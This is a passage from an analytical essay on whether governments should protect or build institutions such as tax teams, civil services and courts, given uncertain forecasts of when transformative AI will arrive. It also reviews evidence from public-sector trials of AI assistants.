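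The IRS also lost people who knew how to use AI. Its inventory of AI applications had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Part of that increase came from better record-keeping, but the agency had started 84 of the projects within the previous three years. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team that oversaw AI use lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Another team, under the chief technology officer, lost half its people and stopped or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

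Some of the damage could grow over time. IRS officials told GAO that fewer auditors will mean fewer audits, and therefore less data for training the models that pick out returns worth auditing. They also expected the skills gaps to be hard to close, because of a hiring freeze and because some of the experts had found other jobs. Around the same time, the Treasury was telling its technology staff to adopt AI immediately.

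### How fast democratic checks can weaken

Democratic restraints weakened just as quickly. The United States' score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues report that Hungary under Viktor Orbán took more than four years to fall as far, Serbia eight, and India and Türkiye about a decade.

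In this unusually fast decline, Congress's ability to restrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 on its own scale. The courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

These numbers are uncertain estimates based on the judgements of experts, usually at least five per question. The V-Dem Steering Committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score in 2025, and even the top of that range is well below the best estimate for 2024. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year fall than the American one. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. Falls this large are rare, and most countries are about as democratic now as they were in 2015, so efforts to protect institutions need not assume that every democracy is about to lose them.

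Gains have usually come more slowly. Among the countries now becoming more democratic without having recently declined, the Gambia has improved most, by 0.412 points since 2016. That averages a little under 0.05 points a year. At that rate, a country would need about four years to gain what the United States lost in one.

But declines often reverse. Nord and colleagues report that countries have turned around roughly 70% of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave, most often around the end of the first electoral cycle. They think it helps if courts, legislatures and election authorities still work, if the opposition and civil society are organised, and if people act early. In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. V-Dem's scores for 2025 predate that election,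 and it is too soon to know whether the new Congress will recover the powers that the old one gave up.

### Preventing losses when time is short

When timelines are short, the slowness of institution building is a reason to protect existing institutions rather than start new ones. Suppose transformative AI will arrive in five years, and a good tax analytics team takes eight years to build. A team started now would not be ready in time. Saving an existing team from closure would preserve five years of its work before AI arrives, and the team would still be there for the transition. Even if the attempt had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the closure, it would add half a year of the team's work on average, plus a one-in-ten chance of having the team during the transition.

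The case for defending an old team over building a new one is weaker if the new team would be useful while half-built, or if the old one would have survived anyway. Some institutions are also not worth defending. Georgia was better off without its traffic police, and a campaign to save their jobs would have done harm. The argument applies to institutions that do useful work, are in real danger and would take a long time to replace.

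Protection can also fail against a determined government. *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, points out that Congress had funded the staff the administration cut. By November 2025 the cuts had gone well past the 6% that the president had proposed in his own budget. Federal judges ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed probationary workers, but higher courts suspended the orders. In November Congress did ban formal layoffs until the end of January 2026 and cancel those begun since October.

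That ban protected some jobs, but formal layoffs accounted for only about 2% of the year's departures. GAO found that 83% of those who left had resigned or retired, including about 129,000 who took an offer of several months' pay to leave. Fear of being laid off probably persuaded some of them to accept. Still, a ban on layoffs alone cannot keep people who are offered money to leave and have good prospects elsewhere.

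A much more modest measure at the IRS worked better for a while. The agency let filing-season staff accept the resignation offers in early 2025 but made them stay until mid-May or the end of June. As a result, it finished that season with about as many people processing returns and answering taxpayers as the year before. It handled paper returns in 16 days on average, down from 20, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). The protection ended when those employees left. Chen notes that the average time for a paper return over the whole fiscal year, which ended in September, rose from 27 days to 36.

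## Weighing slow reforms against a range of arrival dates

The case for saving an existing tax team instead of building a new one assumed that transformative AI would arrive in exactly five years, but nobody knows the date. Under that assumption, a reform that takes six years counts as worthless, even though it would help if AI arrived a year or two later than that. A better approach would give some weight to every period in which a reform might help, and estimate how much of the reform would be in place by then.

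### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

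By November, these forecasts had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, gave this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

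Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4%. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

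Other people have also shortened their timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) now expects AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a shorter timeline in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

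Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted in late November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They mainly disagree about what happens if better AI has to work with a fixed stock of computer chips. Kokotajlo expects AI to find so many efficiency improvements that progress accelerates enormously anyway, while Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that. Erdil still thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

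The latest arrival date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" about artificial general intelligence. Their median was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The milestone was AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its estimate.

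There is some reason to distrust the longer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These were short-range predictions, though, and someone who guessed too low for 2026 could still be right about 2040.

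These dates refer to different achievements, so they can't simply be averaged. But they run from next year to the middle of the century, so a plan that makes sense for only one of them is risky.

### When people make the important decisions

Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a mid-2026 post on a blog run by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that for planning, it is more useful to ask when people will make the decisions that determine AI's effects. The post defines a period's "decision importance" as the share of those effects determined by decisions made in that period.

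People have probably made some important decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after AI becomes powerful enough to threaten human survival. If people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use what AI can do, so even a late reform could help.

The post takes its numbers from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt's estimates of decision importance are noticeably later:

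- 15% before 2029
- 25% in 2029–32
- 20% in 2033–36
- 40% after 2036

These are one person's rough figures from a conversation, and Greenblatt's views on timing change. In April, Greenblatt had nearly doubled the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The decision-importance figures also predate METR's estimate of how much AI is accelerating research.

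To show why the distinction matters, the Multiplier post considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree. The degree would make this person 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033 and nothing afterwards counted, the two options would tie, because seven years of ordinary work equals five years at 1.4 times the effect. Weighting the years by decision importance favours the degree. The student gives up the 15% of decision importance that falls before 2029 but gains 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036, which is 18%.

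A government faces much the same choice when it can have a modest improvement now or a better one later.

### Leverage, and how it reverses the result

The importance of a decision does not determine how much difference one more person or one more dollar can make. The post calls that difference "leverage" and relies on two of Greenblatt's arguments that it is higher if AI arrives soon.

Neglectedness is one reason to prioritize scenarios in which AI arrives soon. If AI takes longer, many more people, including world leaders, will probably be working on its dangers by then, and existing projects will have had more time to produce results, so each additional person will make less difference. Tractability is another reason. If AI arrives soon, we probably already know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge, so it is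 easier to direct work at the right people and technologies.

The post multiplies decision importance by 3 before 2029, by 1 from 2029 to 2036, and by one-third after that. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
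| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

With these weights the master's degree clearly loses. The student gives up 44% to gain 40% of 43%, or about 17%.

The post says of the multipliers, "Quite possibly these are totally wrong". They come from the median answers Coefficient Giving staff gave in 2024 to a slightly different question. According to the post, the arguments for a stronger tilt towards the early years are about as good as those for a weaker one.

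Another problem is that the post applies the multipliers to calendar periods, although they describe worlds in which AI arrives early or late. If AI automates its own research in 2028, people may make some of the most important decisions about AI in 2030. Those decisions belong to a short-timeline world and arguably deserve the higher multiplier too, which would make the weights less lopsided.

The neglectedness argument also applies rather poorly to institutional reform. As AI becomes more alarming, more people will surely go into AI policy, but it is much less clear that they will go into procurement law or work on judicial appointments.

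### Three reforms compared

The same weights can measure how well a reform's timing fits the important decisions. For each period p, let d be the decision importance, l the leverage multiplier and s the average share of the reform in place. Then

timing value = Σ (dₚ × lₚ × sₚ) / Σ (dₚ × lₚ)

A reform that is complete from the start scores 100%. One that is never in place scores zero.

The shares in the following comparison are invented for illustration, but their order follows the evidence that governments can fix a single agency much faster than a whole legal system. "Expert hiring" means recruiting specialists who can test AI systems and advise ministers about them. Procurement and civil-service reform changes how ministries buy technology and recruit and promote staff. Rule-of-law reform makes courts more independent and gets officials to obey them.

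| Share in place | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert hiring | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Procurement and civil service | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule of law | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

Without a leverage adjustment, procurement and civil-service reform gets half of the 25% weight on 2029–32, all of the 20% on 2033–36 and all of the 40% on later years, for a total of 72.5%. The next table repeats the calculation for all three reforms with different weights. A hard deadline at the end of 2028 puts all the weight on the years up to then. The last column reverses the leverage adjustment, assuming that effort achieves more if AI arrives late.

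| Timing value | Deadline at end of 2028 | No leverage adjustment | Multipliers 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | Multipliers 1/2, 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert hiring | 50% | 92.5% | 78% | 97% |
| Procurement and civil service | 0% | 72.5% | 44% | 85% |
| Rule of law | 0% | 35% | 14.5% | 49% |

The two slower reforms are worthless only under the hard deadline. Even with multipliers that strongly favour the early years, procurement and civil-service reform keeps almost half of its potential value and rule-of-law reform about a seventh. The claim that short timelines make institution building pointless therefore depends on near certainty about the date and on the assumption that nothing important remains to be decided afterwards.

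The faster reform scores higher whatever the weights, because at least as much of it is in place in every period. The weights only change the size of the gap. Without a leverage adjustment, rule-of-law reform would have to do about 2.6 times as much good as expert hiring, once both were complete, to make up for arriving later. With the multipliers from the Multiplier post, it would have to do 5.4 times as much, and with the reversed multipliers, about twice as much. I don't find any of these ratios absurd, because independent courts affect a country in many more ways than 50 good AI specialists could.

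New forecasts can matter as much as the choice of multipliers. Suppose someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November update changed the decision importance to 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%. Before any leverage adjustment, the timing values would be 80% for expert hiring, 45% for procurement and civil service, and 15% for the rule of law. Greenblatt's numbers give almost the same value for the rule of law after the adjustment. With the multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 applied as well, the value for rule-of-law reform would fall to about 4%, and the reform would have to do nearly 15 times as much good as expert hiring to compete.

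Someone closer to Erdil's view might instead choose 5%, 15%, 20% and 60%, which gives 97.5%, 87.5% and 50%. Disagreement about timelines should therefore affect a funder's view of court reform far more than its view of hiring specialists, which looks well timed under almost every set of probabilities.

### Which multipliers suit institutional work

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a way to choose among these multipliers. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separates two kinds of benefit:

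takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the future without a takeover × probability of avoiding one

Preventing a takeover and making the world go better each increase the value of the other, because a takeover would waste the improvement.

Forethought finds that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Skilled people who can start immediately should focus on the early end of that range, since there would be little time to train anyone else. Funders should focus on the later end, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. Work to improve the future if no takeover happens probably has the most leverage if automation is ten or more years away.

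Hiring experts mostly counts as work against takeover, at least if the specialists test dangerous systems. Multipliers that favour the early years seem reasonable for specialists who could start next month. Strengthening courts and legislatures mostly counts as trajectory work, since Forethought's examples of that work include preventing AI-enabled coups. Procurement and civil-service reform could help with both.

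Forethought's main argument alone doesn't support the last column of the table for courts. The argument is that humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will probably improve more slowly once it starts doing its own research. But a probability can't rise above 100%, which limits how high the multiplier for later arrival can go. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% if AI arrives before 2029, 80% from 2029 to 2036 and 90% after that. The multipliers would then be about 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, which give rule-of-law reform a timing value of 38%, barely above the unadjusted 35%.

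For survival alone to produce multipliers of 1/2, 1, 1 and 2, the chance of avoiding takeover before 2029 would have to be 25% or less. Some people think the risk is that high. To accept these multipliers, everyone else would need to believe that reformers can improve the future much more if they have longer, and Forethought is undecided about that. More time would bring better understanding and more money. It would also loosen the AI safety community's close ties with today's leading companies, as governments or Chinese developers took over more of the work.

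Weaker ties to AI companies matter less to someone reforming a civil service. If governments are more likely to run AI projects on longer timelines, their competence matters more in those cases. Slower progress would also give institutions more warning of problems and more chance to use AI to solve them. I would therefore use multipliers for procurement and civil-service reform that are roughly equal across arrival dates, or slightly higher for later ones.

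### Authoritarian influence on longer timelines

The strongest argument against a later arrival is that the United States may no longer be in the lead. Most of today's leading AI companies are American, and the United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips. Forethought thinks China is more likely to have caught up if transformative AI takes longer, and that the two countries would be about equally likely to lead by 2045.

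This affects the note's estimates of how good the future would be without an AI takeover. For each scenario, two people estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving power with people whose values are good enough, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or compromise, then multiplied the four probabilities. The 2035 scenario came out 30–50% better than 2027 and 55–90% better than 2045. Greater authoritarian influence lowered the value for 2045 the most, while extreme concentration of power had the largest negative effect for 2027.

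Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

These figures are fragile. One person's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the reported 0.14, so the 90% figure should be nearer 75%. Forethought also says the estimates could easily have put the short timeline first if made on another day, and it considers the conceptual point more important than the numbers.

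The note's reasoning about concentrated power is more useful for American court reform, and it conflicts with the general advice to aim at long timelines. One estimator put the chance that the United States gains a big enough lead to dominate every other country at 85% in the 2027 scenario, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. The same person put the risk of a coup in the United States, if it did become dominant, at 22%, 10% and 7% in those scenarios. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of about 19%, 5.5% and 2.5%.

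If stronger checks could remove the same fraction of that risk whenever AI arrived, their leverage compared with 2035 would be about 3.4 times as high in the 2027 scenario and less than half as high in 2045. These ratios are close to the multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 in the Multiplier post, which uses a different argument. The pattern also fits Forethought's formula, because the achievable improvement can fall faster with time than the probability of surviving to enjoy it rises.

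The estimator's remaining risk comes mainly from China. The estimator thought extreme concentration of power was about 50% likely if China became dominant, which contributes 5 percentage points of risk in the 2027 scenario and 25 in the 2045 scenario. Reforming American or European courts would do little to reduce this risk.

If those guesses are roughly right, American checks on power matter most in the years when a new rule-of-law programme has nothing in place. That makes the programme look worse and defending existing courts and legislatures look better, since those institutions are already largely in place in every period. For a country that will never dominate the world through AI, this risk gives little reason to weight one period more than another, so equal multipliers are a better starting point.

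### Size, cost and sign

A timing value is only one factor in a reform's worth. A rough estimate of value for money would be

value per dollar = timing value × effect when complete / cost

A reform's effect once complete can vary far more than its timing value. With the unadjusted weights, to be as cost-effective as expert hiring, rule-of-law reform has to do 2.6 times as much good if it costs the same, and 26 times as much if it costs ten times as much. A cheap change to how a country chooses its judges could easily meet this requirement even if a nationwide court-building programme would not.

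A reform's effect can also be negative, since a more capable state may not be a better one. In that case a high timing value makes matters worse, because the reform takes effect early enough to harm the important decisions.

Decision importance includes choices that no state reform can affect, such as those an AI company makes without telling anyone. A country with no leading AI company and little diplomatic influence may affect only a tiny part of the total importance. Its reforms may still be very good for its own citizens, but the weights capture almost none of that benefit.

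The shares are also based on a steady build-up, regardless of what AI does. AI could speed up the training of officials, or a frightening incident could persuade a parliament to pass a reform within a month after refusing it for years. A rapid transition could instead draw attention away from a half-finished reform and stop it. The shares would then depend on when AI arrived, and a funder would need a separate row for each scenario.

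The slow reforms depend most on the period after 2036. Rule-of-law reform gets 30 of its 35 percentage points of unadjusted timing value from that period, assuming courts still restrain the powerful once AI can do most human work. If they don't, its value falls to 5%, while expert hiring would keep 52.5% even if it also stopped mattering after 2036.

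## Whether AI would supply the missing competence itself

The timing values assumed that a reform is useful for as long as it stays in place, which overstates its worth if AI later does the same job better. A finance ministry that spent eight years learning to forecast revenue would gain little from the skill if, in the ninth year, anyone could buy better forecasts from an AI company for a few dollars.

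With the unadjusted weights, procurement and civil-service reform had a timing value of 72.5%. That value would fall to 32.5% if AI made the reform redundant after 2036, or to 12.5% if AI made it redundant after 2032.

### The case for leaving it to AI

Weak governments are short of people who can carry out their policies, and AI could make that skilled labour cheap. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) imagines a US securities regulator that scans constantly for market manipulation, an export-control office that monitors compliance automatically, and software that detects waste or corruption and reports it to the right congressional committee. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi (2025) adds forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers, and tools that help rival parties negotiate agreements and verify them.

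Poor countries might gain the most. The 249-year projection for Bangladesh is based on the country's recent pace of improvement. If its tax office could rent AI systems to do the work of a thousand competent analysts, it would not have to wait for schools and universities to train that many people. Many countries adopted mobile phones without ever building a full landline network, and perhaps poor countries could skip decades of administrative reform in the same way.

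If this is right, a donor should put off most institution building and make sure that AI is safe and widely available.

### Problems that arrive before the help does

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects the wider view that aligning AI is the only thing worth working on now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Human research effort grows by under 5% a year, while total AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive work. Institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to a century of ordinary progress with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day.

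They accept that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drugs without it only helps until then. But they describe several conditions under which waiting is a mistake, and each applies to some institutional work.

A problem may arise before AI can help with it. AI could become good at distorting public debate before anyone can use it to govern such distortion competently. An electoral commission facing large amounts of AI-written propaganda in 2027 could not use a superintelligence that won't exist until 2030. More advanced systems also could not help against a successful attempt to seize power with moderately advanced AI, because whoever seized power would control them.

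People may also be setting precedents now that will still bind them later. Countries are working out norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last major agreement has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. It may have lasted partly because hardly anyone could exploit the resources it covers, so a treaty signed in 2027 might be much harder to uphold. Still, governments would probably find it easier to agree on sensible rules before those resources are worth fighting over.

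More intelligence also doesn't necessarily shorten time lags. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced. The agency has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 calendar days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that this was "possibly" the reason for the delay, and 15 days would explain about half of it at most. But the example still supports their point, because even if an AI reviewer could read all the trial data in minutes, the notice period would be 15 days. Someone with legal authority has to create an exception for emergencies, preferably in advance.

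Terms of office create longer lags. A US senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, and transformative AI may well have arrived by then. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge an AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want voters and others to think now about who will be in charge.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it developed superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to most decision-makers than a 20% chance of having everything. For example, if a country values a share *s* at √*s*, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Two political parties could also agree on limits to a president's use of AI while both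 still fear losing the next election. Either agreement would need a way to make the winner keep it. For the parties, that means courts and a legislature that already work well enough to enforce the limits.

Early work can change when AI help arrives, how good it is and who gets it. In 2025 a British or American civil servant working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. A ministry can revise its restrictions on AI use, organise its data and train its staff before it urgently needs advice. AI companies can make their systems less likely to flatter ministers. Wider access also matters, because a small group is harder to hold to account if only its members have superintelligent advisers.

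These conditions show that some work besides alignment cannot wait. They are a much weaker argument for general reform, because most of the examples are narrow. Changing a notice period or a procurement rule may take a year or two and doesn't require transforming the civil service. A reformer could use the conditions to test a particular reform by asking whether the opportunity for it will close before AI can do the same work. Stronger protection for judges might pass this test, but a programme to teach clerks to write clearer letters probably would not.

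### The adoption gap

AI can't make a government more competent if officials don't use it. In April 2025 Vaintrob argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, though historically for less than half of federal IT spending.

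Vaintrob blames scarce technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems, legal requirements and incentives that punish a failed experiment more than they reward a successful one. Most of these problems are old, so they will probably persist. Meanwhile, companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next system well.

Even a constant delay could become more harmful if AI improves at an accelerating rate. Suppose the usefulness of the best AI doubles each year, from 8 to 16 to 32 on some scale, and an agency is always one year behind. The usefulness of the agency's AI rises from 4 to 8 to 16, so the gap also grows from 4 to 8 to 16. But the ratio stays at two to one, so whether the agency is worse off depends on the task. A regulator trying to catch a company that hides its violations with better AI is at greater risk than an office that issues fishing licences.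 Vaintrob also thinks the gap might stop growing if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

Adoption has since accelerated. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026) counted more than 3,600 reported uses of AI across 41 agencies in 2025. That was 69% more than in 2024 and about five times the 710 reported in 2023. Some of the uses are significant, including processing benefits and supporting police investigations.

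These numbers make the government look less sluggish than it did to Vaintrob, but they do not show that it is catching up with companies, which were adopting AI too. They are also a crude measure. Agencies report their own uses, and some listed ordinary statistical software. The Department of Defense, the heaviest user by Vaintrob's account, does not have to report. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% had not got past a pilot.

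The growth is also uneven. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. The large agencies' share of the total rose from 69% to 76% in a year. Small agencies might need AI most because they have the fewest staff, but they also have the fewest people who can set it up.

Federal hiring for AI skills has fallen. Brookings found 318 federal job listings that specified AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. The dismissals of 2025 fell heavily on recent recruits, because they were easier to remove, and many of the government's AI specialists had been there for less than a year. Agencies also start planning their budgets a year and a half before a fiscal year begins, so in spring 2025 they had to guess which AI tools they would want in October 2026.

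Giving officials access to AI doesn't mean they will use it. Japan's Digital Agency provides government employees with a generative AI system called Gen-nai, but 31.2% of respondents to its first user survey said they used it rarely or never, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026).

### What trials of AI assistants have measured

One of the better experiments comes from the Central Bank of Ireland. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) recruited 143 of the bank's staff and let each choose between answering questions about an insurance company's long regulatory report and analysing a large insurance dataset. After a baseline test, the researchers randomly gave some participants a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Graders then scored the answers without knowing who had used the tool.

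On the documents task, people with AI scored 2.21 on average and those without it 1.89, a 17% improvement. They reported taking 33 minutes instead of 50. On the data task, people with AI did worse, scoring 32.3 out of 40 against 36.5, and saved no significant amount of time.

AI helped most when the answer was in one part of the report, and people using it did worse when they had to combine information from throughout it. The result on the data task is probably out of date, since models have improved enormously since GPT-4o. The control group also had a spreadsheet with ready-made pivot tables, which suited the task. But the experiment shows that a tool can make staff worse at a task they could do well without it, and a manager who looked only at the documents task would have missed this.

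Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ran a much larger trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It gave 3,549 staff access for six months ending in March 2025. They saved an average of 19 minutes a day, about 4% of a working day, and 73% reported better work, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). The design was weaker than the Irish one. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction and work quality* (2026) notes that the department did not allocate licences randomly, had no data from before the trial and relied on what staff said about their own work. Most participants worked in central offices, so the trial provides little evidence about serving the public.

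Saving time also doesn't always mean getting more done. The Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot with 1,000 staff. Most saved time, especially on written work, but some tasks took longer. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity (Civil Service World, *Copilot*, 2025). Staff may have spent it on useful work that nobody measured, or on longer breaks.

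None of this shows that officials made better decisions. An official can save 19 minutes and still draft a bad regulation. Moss, Clayton and Green divide a good decision into six parts. The Irish experiment tested two of them, gathering evidence and reasoning from it, on questions the researchers had already framed. It could not test whether AI helps a government choose sensible goals, think of better options or act on what it learns.

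Legal work comes closer, because reviewers have to accept or reject something. When a defendant never responds, a court can issue a default judgment without anyone on the other side pointing out mistakes in the claim.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate across 204 paired comparisons. For one kind of major error, they correctly rejected 33 percentage points more of the faulty requests. This is a real gain in the quality of decisions, but the task had fixed requirements and a checkable answer, unlike deciding whether to build a prison or raise a tax.

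### Can weak states skip the reforms?

Some evidence supports the hope that AI could help weak states most. In the Irish experiment, people who scored in the bottom half on the baseline test benefited most on the documents task. With AI, their average score rose from 1.38 to 2.12, almost matching the 2.28 average of AI users from the top half.

A trial with American caseworkers, who help people apply for public benefits, supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which seeing the chatbot's answers improved the accuracy of 125 caseworkers by an estimated 40% on average. The gains were larger on harder questions, and the researchers think newer staff have most to gain. If a chatbot can partly replace years of experience, it should be especially useful in a country with few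 experienced officials.

But the experiment used hypothetical questions, and the answers came from a carefully tested chatbot. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, about 65% of caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time and was highest where managers kept encouraging it and colleagues helped one another. Weak states have fewer well-run offices that provide this kind of support.

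AI also needs accurate and complete government information. *Lessons unlocked*, the New Zealand Government's account of its own AI assistant pilot, reports that the assistant struggled when official information was outdated, inconsistent or badly organised. Some of the countries that might benefit most from AI have registered fewer than 40% of births. An AI system could help register the rest, for instance by talking parents through a form in their own language, but it cannot pay child benefit for a child the state has no record of.

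Governments in poorer regions already use many AI systems, with little independent checking of whether they work. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites 234 known algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, it found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years.

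The organisation Eticas audited one Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children, which scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. The auditors concluded that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children unlike those in its training data. Their report, delivered in March 2020, has never been published. This looks like isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the form of a capable institution without its function, though here the form is a prediction system rather than a budget law.

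Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill. They think people will learn to audit AI once funders require and pay for it. They sell and conduct such audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible. It also strengthens the case for AI, because automated auditors could soon make audits much cheaper.

AI could make auditors more capable, but it could not force officials to give them access. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and failed because it could not get access, a problem that more skill would not have solved. In Buenos Aires, ordinary experts were enough because a court could compel disclosure. The court ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives, and the experts discovered that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000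 people who were not on the fugitive list. The system was ruled unconstitutional.

### Suppliers, drafts and oversight

A government that relies on AI usually relies on the companies that make it. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal systems whose origins agencies disclosed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, describes heavy reliance on a few foreign suppliers. Political disputes can disrupt access to a supplier. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a public dispute over surveillance, autonomous weapons and alleged political bias. An office that relies on one company's models could lose them because of a dispute in which it had no part.

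Choosing and supervising suppliers takes skill as well. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025), a study of São Paulo, argues that a state needs technical competence to select, customise and monitor AI systems. This is a problem for the idea that AI would let governments skip reform, because those that most need AI are the least able to tell a good system from a bad one.

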